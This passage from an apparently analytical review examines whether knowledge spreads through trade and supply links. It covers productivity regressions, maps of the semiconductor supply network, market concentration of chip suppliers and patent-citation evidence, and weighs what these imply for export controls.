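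*Technology Diffusion on the International Trade Network* (Ferrier, Reyes and Zhu, 2015) measures how widely technologies were used rather than TFP, covering 24 technologies in 145 countries from 1962 to 2000. It also measures each country's distance from the users of a technology along the trade network. A link is short when two countries trade a lot and the partner already uses the technology heavily. For 20 of the 24 technologies, more than 90% of the shortest paths ran through other countries.

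Countries closer to existing users adopted 16 of the technologies more intensively, including mobile phones, the internet and electricity (17 in the paper's text, but 16 in its table of results). They adopted telegrams, mail and railways less intensively, which the paper interprets as better-connected countries dropping old technologies sooner. They also adopted personal computers, the technology closest to AI chips, less intensively, which is hard to explain as obsolescence in the 1990s.

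A worldwide boom in mobile phones could produce much of this pattern, because the distance shrinks automatically as partners use a technology more and the equation has no constants for individual years. The data also count users, so a country with many televisions per head may not know how to make them.

### Sorting exporters by centrality

Ito's study, unlike these, tested whether some exporters are better sources than others because of their place in the network. It covered 21 importing countries and 14 manufacturing industries from 1995 to 2007. The data come from the World Input–Output Database, which records what each industry in each country sells to every other.

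Ito first calculated how much research each purchase contains:

V = D (I − B)⁻¹ f

D is the research stock behind each unit of an industry's output, B records the inputs needed per unit, and f is the value of exports to final buyers. The middle term adds up inputs, inputs to those inputs, and so on. If a Czech buyer orders a Dutch machine that contains a German laser, the calculation assigns some Dutch and some German research to the order. The research stocks are calculated using the know-how formula from the previous section, with 15 percent becoming obsolete each year.

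Ito next scored each country's position in each industry using a weighted form of Katz–Bonacich centrality with a decay factor of 0.5. Each country got one score as a supplier and another as a buyer, both excluding domestic trade. For each industry and year, Ito divided the countries into thirds on each score. Countries in the top third on both scores counted as high centrality, those in the bottom third on both as low, and the rest as middle. The high group is meant to contain countries that gather knowledge through what they buy and pass it on through what they sell. It covered about 27 percent of cases, the middle group 47 percent and the low group 26 percent.

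Finally, Ito regressed TFP on the research content of domestic goods and, separately, on the research arriving from high, middle and low exporters. A constant for each year removes the worldwide trends that weakened Coe and Helpman's test. Ito ran the regression once for research from the seven more centralised exporting industries and once for the other seven. The first set includes electrical and optical equipment, the category that contains chips. For the less centralised industries, no estimate for foreign research was significant at the 5 percent level.

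The table gives Ito's estimates for the more centralised industries, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns show sums of coefficients from a version that let the effects change in 2002.

| Exporters' centrality | All importers | European importers | All importers, one-year lag | All importers, 1995–2001 | All importers, 2002–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.040 (0.019) | 0.063 (0.019) | 0.026 (0.014) | 0.056 | 0.032 |
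| Middle | 0.034 (0.014) | 0.036 (0.015) | 0.025 (0.014) | 0.015 | 0.055 |
| Low | 0.015 (0.008) | 0.008 (0.011) | 0.011 (0.008) | 0.018 | 0.003 |

Each number is an elasticity, so if the research arriving from high-centrality exporters rises by 10 percent, the importing industry's TFP is about 0.4 percent higher. Ito concludes that central countries gather and spread knowledge and that, contrary to Keller, it matters where a country buys its imports.

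### How firm is the ranking?

For all importers, the estimates for high and middle exporters differ by 0.006. If their errors were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.024, four times its size. In Europe the difference is 0.027, with a standard error again of about 0.024. Only the European difference between high and low exporters (0.055, with a standard error of about 0.022) is unlikely to be due to chance. These standard errors may be too small, because Ito calculated them by grouping the data into 14 industries, and this method tends to understate uncertainty when there are few groups.

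The ranking also changes over time. For all importers together, high-centrality exporters were well ahead of the middle group from 1995 to 2001, at 0.056 against 0.015, but from 2002 the middle group was ahead, at 0.055 against 0.032. In Europe, high-centrality exporters stayed ahead, but the gap shrank from 0.031 to 0.007. A government that wanted to restrict the most valuable sources of research in 2007 would have chosen different exporters depending on whether it looked at Europe or at all importers.

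The gap nearly disappears when research is lagged by a year, at 0.026 against 0.025. If central countries were especially good at passing on knowledge, one would expect their advantage to last at least as long as customers take to absorb it.

Some of the tests support Ito. If high centrality is redefined as the top five countries and middle as the next five, the estimates for high, middle and low centrality keep the same order, at 0.037, 0.028 and 0.016 for all importers. Central exporters have the clearest advantage when the importers are the five most advanced economies in the sample (France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States), with a high-centrality estimate of 0.058 and a middle one slightly below zero. With the top-five definition, however, the high-centrality estimate for these importers is no longer significant.

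Another problem is that elasticities compare equal percentage changes, and one percent of the high-centrality exporters' contribution is far more research than one percent of the middle group's. High-centrality exporters supplied about 85 percent of all foreign research content in 1995 and 73 percent in 2007, when the middle group's share had risen to about 26 percent. By Ito's main estimates, halving the research content from high-centrality exporters would be associated with a fall in TFP of about 2.7 percent, and halving the middle group's with a fall of about 2.3 percent. At 2007 shares, halving the high group's contribution removes 36 percent of all foreign research content, and halving the middle group's removes only 13 percent. Per unit of research, the middle group's exports were therefore associated with more than twice the gain in TFP.

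The equation cannot describe a complete ban. Because it uses logarithms, it predicts an infinite loss if any group's contribution falls to zero, even the low group's, which was about 1 percent of the total. The estimates come from ordinary year-to-year changes among countries that kept trading with one another.

Ito also measures centrality and research content with the same input–output table. An industry that sells widely abroad tends to score well on both, so the high group consists largely of big exporters. Ito did not compare exporters that send out equal amounts of research from different places in the network, which would be needed to show that position itself matters. It would also have been useful to run Keller's check, which sorts the countries into three groups at random many times and counts how often one group comes out ahead by as much as the central one did.

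The results for domestic research are also strange. Outside the five most advanced economies, a country's own research had a slightly negative estimated effect, whereas Coe and Helpman found it about as valuable as foreign research. Ito attributes this to the relatively small share of domestic research in these countries' goods; in Japan, by comparison, the share is 96 percent or more. Alternatively, thirteen years may be too short a period to estimate the effect once the constants for country, industry and year have absorbed most of the variation.

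Finally, Ito traces the middle group's rise partly to countries that rank high as suppliers but only in the middle as buyers. If these countries were valuable sources of knowledge, a country may only need to sell widely and do good research to be one, and the wide buying that defines a knowledge hub may add little. Ito did not estimate these countries' effect separately, so the evidence for this is the growing share of research they supplied.

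### The missing East Asian chipmakers

Japan is the only Asian country in Ito's regression. China, Taiwan and Korea are in the input–output table, so they affect the centrality scores, but the regression does not include them as importers or as exporters whose research could raise productivity elsewhere. Ito lacked industry research data for China and Taiwan. Data were available for Korea, but Ito left it out because it was far from the other countries and its research spending was not very high. These omissions may matter more for chips than for cars or chemicals, because they exclude the home countries of TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix and SMIC. Ito also notes that China had replaced Japan as Asia's central hub by 2011, four years after the sample ends.

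*The global network of embodied R&D flows* (Fusillo, Montresor and Vittucci Marzetti, 2024) covers trade, research spillovers and central exporters. It maps R&D flows between 23 industries in 30 countries from 2009 to 2013, treating each industry in each country as a node (690 in total). Nearly every node has links to nearly every other, but a few of them account for most of the value.

An algorithm that follows an imaginary walker along the flows grouped together the industries among which the walker stays for a long time. Most of the groups were single countries, so even in a heavily globalised economy, industries pass research mainly to other industries at home. The main exception was transport equipment, whose groups stretched across many countries. Computers and electronics were a partial exception, with a cross-border group mostly in Central and Eastern Europe. The chip industries of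 Taiwan, Korea, Japan and the Netherlands therefore do not form a single international cluster in this map, although firms in those countries depend on one another for every advanced chip.

The ranking of central industries depended heavily on the score. American computers and electronics ranked first in both 2009 and 2013 by the total value of research passed to others. On a "hub" score, which gives credit for supplying industries that are themselves major recipients, it fell from first to ninth, and Chinese electronics took first place. The electronics industries of Taiwan, Korea and Japan were also among the top twenty hubs in 2009. Hungary's financial industry ranked first in every year on a third score, which measures how tightly an industry's partners trade with each other.

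These flows are calculated rather than observed. If an industry spends 10 percent of the value of its output on research and sells 5 billion dollars in goods to a foreign industry, the map shows a flow of 500 million dollars, regardless of how much the buyer learned, if anything. Fusillo and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not estimate any effect on productivity. Their map can show where East Asian electronics stood in the trade of research-heavy goods, but it cannot be used to test whether a central position made it a better source of knowledge.

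*Recovering latent linkage structures and spillover effects with structural breaks* (2025) estimates which countries' research is linked to which others' productivity from the data, rather than from weights chosen in advance, and lets those links change over time. This suits the chip industry better than fixed trade weights do, because export controls change who supplies whom. A method that assumed the old links would give misleading estimates for the years after 2019 and 2022.

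### From a country to a firm

Even a perfect country-level estimate could mislead a government that is deciding which company to restrict. Suppose a country has ten exporting firms, each with one foreign supplier and one foreign customer, and all twenty of these partners are in different countries. In the trade statistics, the country looks like a hub that buys from ten countries and sells to ten others. But each firm connects only one supplier to one customer, so knowledge from one supplier reaches the other nine customers only if the ten firms learn from each other.

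The figures for Dutch machinery combine ASML with makers of pumps, tractors and packaging machines, so the national average can look ordinary even though ASML has no rival. Coefficients estimated for a whole industry across 21 countries do not describe either ASML or the pump makers.

Firm-level studies avoid this mixing, but those that measure the central firm's own success don't show whether it passes knowledge to its partners. *From centrality to productivity* (2026) estimates that firms in more central positions in an innovation network have higher TFP, with a coefficient of 0.177 and a standard error of 0.018. This strong relation may arise because central firms learn from their many partners, or because productive firms attract partners. Testing whether central firms pass knowledge on would require following their partners' productivity, ideally before and after they began working together.

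Geography is another reason to be careful. Keller, cited by Ito, found that technology diffusion halves with every additional 1,200 kilometres from the five most advanced economies. Germany and Taiwan are roughly 9,000 kilometres apart, so on that rule alone German research would reach Taiwan at less than 1 percent of its original strength. This may be a reasonable average over many industries. *Innovation, Spillovers and Economic Geography* (2025) explains that tacit knowledge tends to stay local because it spreads through repeated contact, while knowledge travels further when it is written down or shared through joint projects and researchers who move abroad. A supplier that stations engineers in a foreign customer's factory creates repeated contact at any distance. How much a chip supplier teaches its customers therefore depends on how it works with them, which trade statistics do not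 record.

The most serious difficulty in applying these estimates to export controls is that total factor productivity (TFP) can rise for two reasons. A factory may buy a better machine for less than the machine is worth to it, or its engineers may learn from the supplier how to raise yields. A ban on the supplier would gradually undo the first gain but little of the second. Both gains show up in the same coefficient, so it cannot be used to tell whether a ban would still work.

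## Maps of the chip supply network and the suppliers they rank as central

Several research groups have mapped the chip industry company by company. Unlike trade statistics, these maps can show each firm's position. The groups disagree about which firms and countries are central, partly because they recorded different links. Their rankings also have little in common with a ranking of production steps by how few companies can carry them out.

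### Links from company websites

Few firms publish their customer lists, but many mention customers and partners on their websites. In *Reconstructing temporal multi-relational firm networks at scale using large language models*, Köse, Diem and colleagues (2026) used these mentions to rebuild the chip industry's network from 2015 to 2025. They started with 21,245 companies whose descriptions in a business database contained words such as "wafer" or "lithography". They then gathered 170 million of the companies' old web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive.

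After discarding pages that did not link to another company on the list, they used the language model GPT-4o-mini to classify the remaining pages, about 200,000 in all, which cost about $130. The model coded each page 0 for no clear relationship, or 1 to 5 for supply in either direction, partnership, or ownership in either direction. The network has more than 1,300 firms over the full period, and about 820 firms with 3,340 links in 2024. In a check against 100 hand-labelled pages, 88 percent of the pages the model marked as showing a relationship did show one, and the model missed about 30 percent of the pages that showed one.

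Nvidia's betweenness rises steeply from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. TSMC's rises from 2020, while Intel's and Arm's fall. One would expect these changes as demand for AI chips grew. Common Crawl had no pages from TSMC, so the researchers collected its press releases and news pages separately. Press releases tend to cover big announcements, so TSMC's score is not quite comparable with the others, and part of its rise could come from a change in what it chose to announce.

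Links between American and Chinese firms dropped sharply in 2020 and collapsed in 2024 and 2025. Köse and colleagues attribute this to trade restrictions and export controls. The timing fits, but a link appears in this network only if a website mentions it, and American companies that still sell to Chinese customers under licence have good reason to stop advertising those sales. Published links may therefore have fallen more than trade.

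During the chip shortage of 2021 and 2022, betweenness fell in most regions, and so did closeness, which measures how few steps separate a firm from the others. This makes it harder to argue that betweenness identifies chokepoints, because one would expect a few bottleneck firms to stand out when carmakers and many other buyers could not get enough chips. Köse and colleagues suggest that the shortage may have broken up the usual hierarchy of suppliers, but they say the reasons are unclear.

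### How many links are missing

Köse and colleagues compared the supply links they found on websites with those in S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. For the 493 companies in both sources, the websites have 1,692 links and the database has 3,031. Only 380 links appear in both, which is 22 percent of the website links and 13 percent of the database links. Random matching would produce about 165 shared links if each firm kept its number of suppliers and customers, so the two sources describe the same industry but cover different parts of it.

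The overlap between the two sources gives a rough estimate of how many links exist among these 493 companies. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Here the calculation is 1,692 × 3,031 / 380, or about 13,500 links, of which the two sources together would contain only about a third. The true number is probably higher, because well-known relationships are more likely to appear in both sources, but links that the language model misread would make the estimate too high.

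The missing links affect the rankings. The rank correlation between the two sources for the 493 companies is only 0.40 by number of customers and 0.38 by number of suppliers, where 1 would mean an identical order. Arm has more customers on the websites, and Samsung has more in the database. The links also have no weights, so a contract worth billions counts the same as a trial order.

### Eight bottleneck firms

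*Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain* (Graham, Dani and Gregoriou, 2026) maps a much smaller network and publishes the betweenness scores. It starts with the largest chip companies in two Bloomberg stock indices and adds their disclosed suppliers and customers, for a total of 122 firms and 140 links. TSMC has by far the highest betweenness, at 4,850. The three main sellers of chip-design software are next, with Mentor Graphics (owned by the German company Siemens) at 2,848, Cadence at 2,441 and Synopsys at 2,378. Tokyo Electron (2,239), Lam Research (1,913), Nvidia (1,756) and ASML (1,201) complete the top eight. One statistical method for finding where the scores level off put the cutoff after fifteen firms and another put it after eight. The paper studies the top eight.

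A network of 122 firms contains 7,260 pairs of firms other than TSMC, so a score of 4,850 puts TSMC on the shortest paths for about two-thirds of them. The calculation also appears to have ignored the direction of sales, because no firm in a network this size could score more than 60 × 61 = 3,660 if goods flowed only one way and never in loops. Without direction, ASML gets some credit for connecting two of its customers, the foundries UMC of Taiwan and Hua Hong of China, although neither sells the other anything through ASML.

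The bigger problem is that the map has so few links. Connecting 122 firms takes at least 121 links, so a map with 140 has almost no alternative routes, and removing a hub appears to cut off firms that in reality have many other suppliers. Firms in this map average about two links each. Köse and colleagues, whose own map averages about eight, cite an average of 30 to 50 in national tax records, which cover nearly all sales between firms in a country.

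The network has so few links that a single one can decide a firm's rank. Nvidia ranks seventh with only four partners. These are probably TSMC and the three design-software companies, all of which Graham and colleagues list as suppliers to Nvidia. If so, many of the shortest routes between the software companies' other customers and TSMC's partners run through Nvidia. Nvidia would rank lower if the map included more of the other chip designers that buy from both TSMC and the software companies.

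Graham and colleagues compared betweenness with other scores calculated on the same network. A firm's betweenness correlates strongly with its number of customers (rank correlation 0.86) but only weakly with the value of its sales to them (0.29). None of the maps in this literature reports firm-level Katz–Bonacich centrality, the score Ito used to sort countries, so it is unknown which chip companies would fall into Ito's high-centrality group.

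The researchers then sorted the eight firms with a version of the Kraljic matrix, a purchasing tool that classifies goods by their effect on profit and by how hard they are to obtain. Their version classifies each supplier by how much its customers depend on it and how much it earns from them. It ranks TSMC and ASML as the most critical firms. Cadence and Synopsys, third and fourth by betweenness, fall in the "non-critical" group because customers have alternatives.

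Ranking ASML higher seems right, given its monopoly on EUV scanners. It is harder to defend ranking the design-software firms lower. A customer unhappy with Synopsys's prices can switch to Cadence, but it has no such option if the United States has barred it from both.

### Countries in the network

Iyetomi, Arai and Ikeda (2026), in *Role of Japanese Firms in the East Asian Electronics Industry*, mapped 15,292 firms and 27,751 links for RIETI, a Japanese government research institute, to see where Japanese firms stand in the industry. They also used data from the commercial provider S&P, and covered the car and aerospace industries along with electronics. They report averages by country rather than ranking firms.

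Taiwanese firms have the highest average betweenness, at about 37,000, followed by firms from Japan (23,300), South Korea (9,700), the United States (8,900) and China (3,300). These values are larger than in the 122-firm map because this map has many more pairs of firms to connect. In the largest cluster of closely linked firms, which contains most of the chip industry, the order is almost the same, but the United States moves ahead of South Korea and the gap to Taiwan narrows.

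Köse and colleagues, by contrast, found that American firms had the highest average betweenness, though it was declining. Part of the difference must come from which firms each study included. Iyetomi and colleagues counted nearly 3,000 American firms, many of them in defence and other industries far removed from chips, and adding small or distant firms lowers an average. An average is also a poor guide to the few firms a government would consider restricting.

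Iyetomi and colleagues also looked for "connector hubs", firms with more than ten links inside their own cluster and a substantial share of links to other clusters. The hubs in the main electronics cluster include Amazon, Samsung and Honeywell, an American industrial group. This definition favors companies that trade with many industries. ASML sells only to chipmakers, so it is unlikely to qualify, no matter how much they depend on it.

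About 1,150 of the 15,292 firms form a core in which following sales leads from any firm to any other. Most makers of chip materials and chipmaking equipment are outside it, with 14 in the core and 97 among the upstream firms that feed it. Because these makers are near the start of supply chains, they will tend to have low betweenness.

The researchers also found that firms with many suppliers tend to have few customers (a rank correlation of −0.26). A knowledge hub needs many of both, which suggests that few firms are well placed to be one. But the data collection method may have produced part of this pattern. If a firm entered the network only because it supplied an electronics company, the map may contain none of its own suppliers.

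### Four networks instead of one

Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, treated design, materials, equipment and finished chips as separate networks of countries. They measured each country's position by strength centrality:

S_i = Σ_j x_ij

Here x_ij is the value of trade between countries i and j, or the number of patent citations between them. The paper calculates the sum separately for what a country sends out and what it takes in. It uses this simple sum instead of betweenness on the grounds that a country's exports of an input show more directly how much of that input's production the country controls.

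| Network | Data | Most central suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Citations among patents filed in Europe, Japan and the United States, 1956–2019 | United States, then Japan |
| Materials | Trade in silicon and hydrogen fluoride, 2019 | China |
| Equipment | Trade in chipmaking equipment, 2019 | Japan, United States, Netherlands |
| Finished chips | Trade in assembled chips, 2019 | Taiwan, South Korea |

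Other countries' patents cite American chip patents almost three times as often as Japanese ones, although Japanese companies filed the most patents. The United States accounted for only 13 percent of trade in finished chips, but it could stop foundries in Taiwan and Korea from supplying Huawei because they needed its technology. A single ranking based on chip trade would not have shown this leverage. Beaumier and Cartwright go further and say that no country is central in two or more of the networks. That depends on the threshold for counting a country as central, since the United States and Japan are near the top in both design and equipment.

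Their second case is a useful test of how reliably a high market share indicates a supplier's importance. In July 2019, during a diplomatic dispute, Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea. At the time, Japan reportedly accounted for about 70 percent of production of high-purity hydrogen fluoride and 90 percent for photoresist and fluorinated polyimide. South Korea drew on its reserves, bought more from China and Belgium, and expanded its own purification plants with help from Japanese firms, some of which moved production to get around the restrictions. Its chip exports in 2021 were only 1.2 percent below their 2018 peak.

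Beaumier and Cartwright conclude that Japan had been less central than people assumed, but they could reach that conclusion only because they knew how the dispute had turned out. Japan could not have predicted from the 2018 trade data how quickly Korea would find replacements. The data were also misleading because the customs category for hydrogen fluoride covers both ordinary and high-purity acid. China therefore appears as the dominant exporter, although Japan was purifying Chinese acid and selling the product that Korean fabs used.

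### Simulated removals

Some researchers simulate removing countries from a trade network and measure the damage. NSDPI's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025), part of a series from an institute at the University of Virginia, did this for the materials used in chips and other electronics. For many key materials, removing the best-connected 10 percent of trading countries was enough to break the network into disconnected pieces.

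This confirms that a few countries hold these networks together, but it only weakly supports restricting central suppliers. If 150 countries trade a material, the test removes fifteen at once, including most of the large producers, which no government could arrange. Like the key-player score, the test also leaves out buyers' ability to find new sellers.

A later paper in the series uses trade data from 2017 to 2024 to rank countries by the shock their removal would cause. NSDPI found the United States disproportionately exposed to exporters of processed materials, especially China, Britain, Germany and the rest of the European Union. China depends less on its suppliers overall but relies heavily on Brazil, Myanmar and Thailand. Brazil appears repeatedly as a supplier both countries need, which a map of chip companies would not have shown.

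In July 2025 NSDPI tried to identify which exporters would be difficult to replace. It looked for countries with a large effect on trade and an unusual pattern of exports, and picked out the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. The researchers say the method gives too little weight to China, which refines nearly all of the world's gallium. They also warn that trade data reflect past investments and habits, so a buyer that always uses the same supplier may never have needed another.

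### Concentration

Market concentration is a simpler measure and needs no network at all. Akimitsu calculated it for each step from minerals to AI models with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess mergers:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ s_i²

where s_i is firm i's share of the market. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equally large firms that would produce the same result. TSMC has about 90 percent of advanced packaging, so the step scores 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out the small firms that make up the rest, but even if a single company held the remaining 10 percent it would add only 100 points.

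Leading-edge lithography scores the maximum of 10,000 for market concentration because ASML is the only seller. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, as a market of about 2.4 equal firms would, and design software scores 2,030. Cloud computing scores 1,410, below the 1,800 threshold above which American authorities consider a market highly concentrated. Gallium scores 9,804, measured by country rather than by firm. For several other steps, Akimitsu gives only the leaders' share. One firm sells about 86 percent of AI accelerators, five firms sell 90 percent of silicon wafers, and Taiwan makes 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips.

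The scores depend on whether sellers are counted by company or by country. Beaumier and Cartwright cite an estimate that American companies hold more than 95 percent of the market for design software, counting Mentor as American despite its German owner. Measured by country, the index for that step would therefore be above 9,000 instead of 2,030. The higher number is the relevant one for a Chinese chip designer facing American export controls, while the lower one is relevant for an ordinary customer choosing between rival products.

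The scores also depend on which products count as one market. Treating all chipmaking equipment as one market suggests moderate concentration, since five firms sell about 70 percent of it, but this hides ASML's monopoly because a fab cannot use an etching tool in place of a scanner. Akimitsu argues that the steps with the highest scores are narrow enough to avoid this problem. The argument is convincing for EUV lithography and advanced packaging.

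Neither the index nor the centrality scores account for how long it would take to replace a supplier. Gallium and EUV scanners have nearly the same score, but alumina and zinc producers outside China could recover gallium by adding equipment to existing plants. Akimitsu cites an assessment that the gallium in these processing streams could supply about five times current production. No existing factory could start making EUV scanners in a similar way.

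### Where ASML, Zeiss and the materials makers fall

The table shows firm-level results alongside the concentration of each firm's main step. A dash means the source gives no result for that firm.

| Firm | Betweenness rank and score, Graham and colleagues | Betweenness trend, Köse and colleagues | Connector hub, Iyetomi and colleagues | Concentration of its step, Akimitsu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
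| TSMC | 1 (4,850) | Rising from 2020 | – | Packaging: 8,100 |
| Mentor (Siemens) | 2 (2,848) | – | – | Design software: 2,030 |
| Cadence | 3 (2,441) | – | – | Design software: 2,030 |
| Synopsys | 4 (2,378) | – | – | Design software: 2,030 |
| Tokyo Electron | 5 (2,239) | – | – | Equipment: top five have 70%, no score |
| Lam Research | 6 (1,913) | – | – | Equipment: top five have 70%, no score |
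| Nvidia | 7 (1,756) | Rising from 2022 | – | Accelerators: one firm has 86%, no score |
| ASML | 8 (1,201) | – | – | EUV lithography: 10,000 |
| SK Hynix | 10 (768) | – | – | HBM: 4,174 |
| Samsung | Outside top 15 | – | Yes | HBM: 4,174 |
| Micron | Outside top 15 | – | – | HBM: 4,174 |
| Amazon | Outside top 15 | – | Yes | Cloud: 1,410 |
| Intel | Outside top 15 | Falling | – | – |
| Arm | Outside top 15 | Falling | – | – |
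| Zeiss | Outside top 15 | – | – | – |
| Shin-Etsu and Sumco | Outside top 15 | – | – | Wafers: top five have 90%, no score |

Betweenness and concentration rank suppliers differently. The two measures can be compared for TSMC, the three design-software companies, Nvidia, ASML and SK Hynix. Nvidia has no official concentration score, but if it is the firm with 86 percent of the accelerator market, the index for its step must be at least 7,396. The rank correlation between the two measures is then about −0.26. With only seven firms, this is not evidence of a negative relationship, but it also does not support using one measure in place of the other. ASML has the highest concentration of the seven and the second-lowest betweenness.

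Zeiss, the German company that makes the optics for ASML's scanners, is an even clearer case. It is ASML's only supplier of them, so a concentration score for this step would be 10,000. In Graham and colleagues' map of ASML and its partners, Zeiss is linked only to ASML. If it has no other links in the full network, its betweenness is zero, for the same reason as the lens maker's in the small supply chain described earlier.

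The unweighted map also doesn't show the size of that link, which Graham and colleagues put at about $3.9 billion a year, more than ASML's sales to Intel. Their dollar figures need some care, though, because they give ASML's sales to TSMC as $193 billion in one place and $5.6 billion in another. The larger figure exceeds ASML's total revenue of about $37 billion.

Materials makers are nearly absent from the firm rankings. The fifteen firms with published scores do not include the wafer makers Shin-Etsu and Sumco, or Entegris, an American supplier of materials and filters that is one of TSMC's leading partners in the same map. They also include no photoresist company, although when Graham and colleagues questioned a panel of British semiconductor specialists, one named suppliers of advanced photoresist as a strategic bottleneck.

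Suppliers' suppliers score low partly because the data are incomplete. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out suppliers further up the chain, and a supplier's supplier can score well only if the map includes it and most of its partners. More complete data would probably raise the scores of wafer and resist makers, which sell to every large fab. The score of Zeiss's chip-optics business would probably rise much less, because it sells to one customer.

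TSMC is the only firm that does well on nearly every measure. It has the highest betweenness in the small map and a rising score in the large one, it is based in the country with the most central firms in the RIETI network, and it dominates a step with an index of 8,100. It is therefore a poor test of whether centrality itself matters, because a government that cut customers off from TSMC would remove a supplier that is both well connected and nearly irreplaceable. Cadence and Zeiss would make a better comparison, since Cadence has many partners and two large rivals, while Zeiss has one customer for its scanner optics and no rival.

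## Patent and company records: whether knowledge follows supply links

Patent records help separate the effect of learning from the effect of buying better machines, which the productivity studies could not do. Piermartini and Rubinova (2014) used patent applications instead of productivity as their measure, because a good imported component raises a factory's output directly but does not by itself make its researchers more inventive. Patents also name their owners and cite earlier patents, so economists can trace links between individual companies. These records suggest that technical knowledge follows supply links, but that only a few of a firm's partners receive much of it.

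### What a citation records

An American patent describes an invention, cites earlier patents and publications, and makes claims that define the owner's rights. The citations help an examiner judge whether the invention is new. Applicants must disclose any relevant earlier work they know of, and they can lose the patent if they hide such work.

A patent citation shows that the inventors, their lawyers or the examiner considered an earlier invention relevant, but not that the inventors learned anything from its owner. Even if they did, the citation does not show whether they read the patent, talked to the owner's engineers or took the product apart.

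Much know-how never appears in patents. Ammonia makers took out more than 200 patents on the Haber-Bosch process, covering the equipment, temperatures and pressures, but kept the details of the catalyst secret. Surveys of American companies have found that chip firms rely more on secrecy than on patents. A chipmaker's process recipes would therefore leave few traces in patent citation data, even if many people knew them.

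Economists have often used patent citations to measure knowledge spillovers, assuming that anyone can learn from a published patent. If that were right, many different firms should cite the most important patents.

### Most citations come from one firm

In *Creative Construction*, Fadeev (2022) studied the most-cited US patents granted from 1976 to 2014, taking the top 1 percent in each year and field of technology by citations received in their first five years. Fadeev then calculated the share of each patent's citations that came from the organisation citing it most. That share averaged about 50 percent for patents granted between 1976 and 2000, and 77 percent for those granted in 2014. Among the most-cited scientific papers, the equivalent share fell from 6 percent to 2 percent.

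One IBM patent received 218 citations, 94 percent of them from Amkor, a packaging company that supplied IBM. *Creative Construction* (Fadeev 2024), a revision of the earlier paper, shows that this was not because Amkor was the only firm working on the same problem. In the narrow class and year that produced the most citations to the IBM patent, companies applied for 1,465 patents. Amkor applied for 20 of these, and 16 cited the IBM patent. Intel applied for 122 and Micron for 101, and none of theirs cited it.

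To estimate how concentrated citations would be if every firm were equally likely to cite, Fadeev then reassigned the citations to all the leading patents at random among patents from the same year and class. Setting aside the concentration that arises because a limited number of firms work in each class, differences in how likely firms were to cite explained about 38 percent of the concentration in 1980 and 79 percent in 2014.

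Inventors who change employer also change what they cite. Stefan Schreck, a Californian inventor of medical devices, cited one particular patent in 15 of 16 patents for Endologix but in none of nine similar patents for Edwards Lifesciences. Across all inventors who had worked for more than one company, citations were about 17 percentage points more concentrated in one employer than expected by chance.

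Fadeev's explanation is that a company gains access to the secrets behind a partner's patent, and an inventor loses that access on leaving the company. Engineers may still take knowledge with them that patent citations don't record. A new employer may steer them away from a former partner's technology for fear of a lawsuit, and unpatented skills leave no citations. Histories of chip engineers who changed employers are better evidence of what they took with them.

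Partners might instead cite each other because they can't plausibly claim ignorance of each other's patents. Fadeev tested this by following patent attorneys who had worked for two different partners of the same patent owner. An attorney who cited a patent heavily for one partner did not go on citing it for the other, so legal caution is unlikely to explain most of the pattern.

### Suppliers, customers and shared suppliers

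The 2022 paper also tested whether a supply link makes a citation more likely. Fadeev matched each patent that cited another with a similar patent, from a different firm, that did not. All the patents belonged to US-listed companies, and the supply links came from the companies' financial reports. A random pair of patents in this comparison had about a 0.21 percent chance of being linked by a citation. The table gives the increase in that chance for different commercial relationships, after controlling for lasting differences between firms and technologies.

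| Relationship between the patents' owners | Increase, in percentage points | Increase relative to 0.21 percent |
|---|---|---|
| The citing firm supplies the cited firm | 0.08 | 38 percent |
| The citing firm buys from the cited firm | 0.07 | 33 percent |
| Both firms sell to the same customer | 0.07 | 33 percent |
| Both firms buy from the same small supplier | 0.03 | 14 percent |

A shared supplier raises the chance of a citation more when it is large relative to its industry. In another version of the test, sharing a very small supplier raised that chance by only about 4 percent, so most of the effect seems to depend on size. Fadeev uses size as a proxy for how hard the supplier would be to replace, but the proxy is rough because a large supplier can be easy to replace and a small one hard.

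These estimates do not prove that trade causes learning. Firms may choose suppliers whose technology already fits their own, and such firms would cite each other more even if they had never done business.

The 2024 revision uses broader data on business relationships, including joint research, licensing and joint ventures. Among listed American companies, partners accounted for 76 percent of citations to other firms' patents granted from 2001 to 2014. The share was 51 percent when only one of the two firms had to be a listed American company, though records of foreign and private firms' partnerships are incomplete.

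The 76 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Fadeev counted two firms as partners if they reported any relationship between 2003 and 2022, even if the citation came before the relationship. About three-quarters of the partner citations fell within the reported period of the relationship. Large technology companies also have ties to many other large companies, so many of their citations would go to partners by chance. The matched comparison in the 2022 paper is better evidence for the same conclusion.

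In the revision, the average number of partners that cited a typical firm fell by 42 percent between 2001 and 2014, even though firms reported more partners. Most of the extra links therefore carried no knowledge that shows up in patents. Measuring centrality by counting every customer and supplier would have made these firms look like better sources of knowledge, even though fewer of their partners were citing them.

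### When a supplier passes on a secret

The 2022 paper models why some suppliers spread their customers' knowledge and others don't. In the model, chipmaker A has found a better process and needs a tool from supplier S, which can build the best version only if A explains the process. A rival chipmaker, B, will enter the market later and also want the tool.

A can't easily sell its secret to B. No court can judge how good a secret is, so B could refuse to pay after hearing it, or A could take the money and reveal nothing useful. The supplier, S, avoids this problem because telling B the secret makes S's tool more valuable to B, so S can charge more for the tool.

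The events happen in this order:

1. A and S agree on a contract. S may promise not to discuss A's technology (confidentiality), promise not to sell to B (exclusivity), or promise neither.
2. A decides whether to explain its process to S, and they settle the price of A's tool.
3. B arrives. If the contract allows it, S tells B the secret and offers the tool at a price that B can accept or refuse.
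4. A and B sell their chips.

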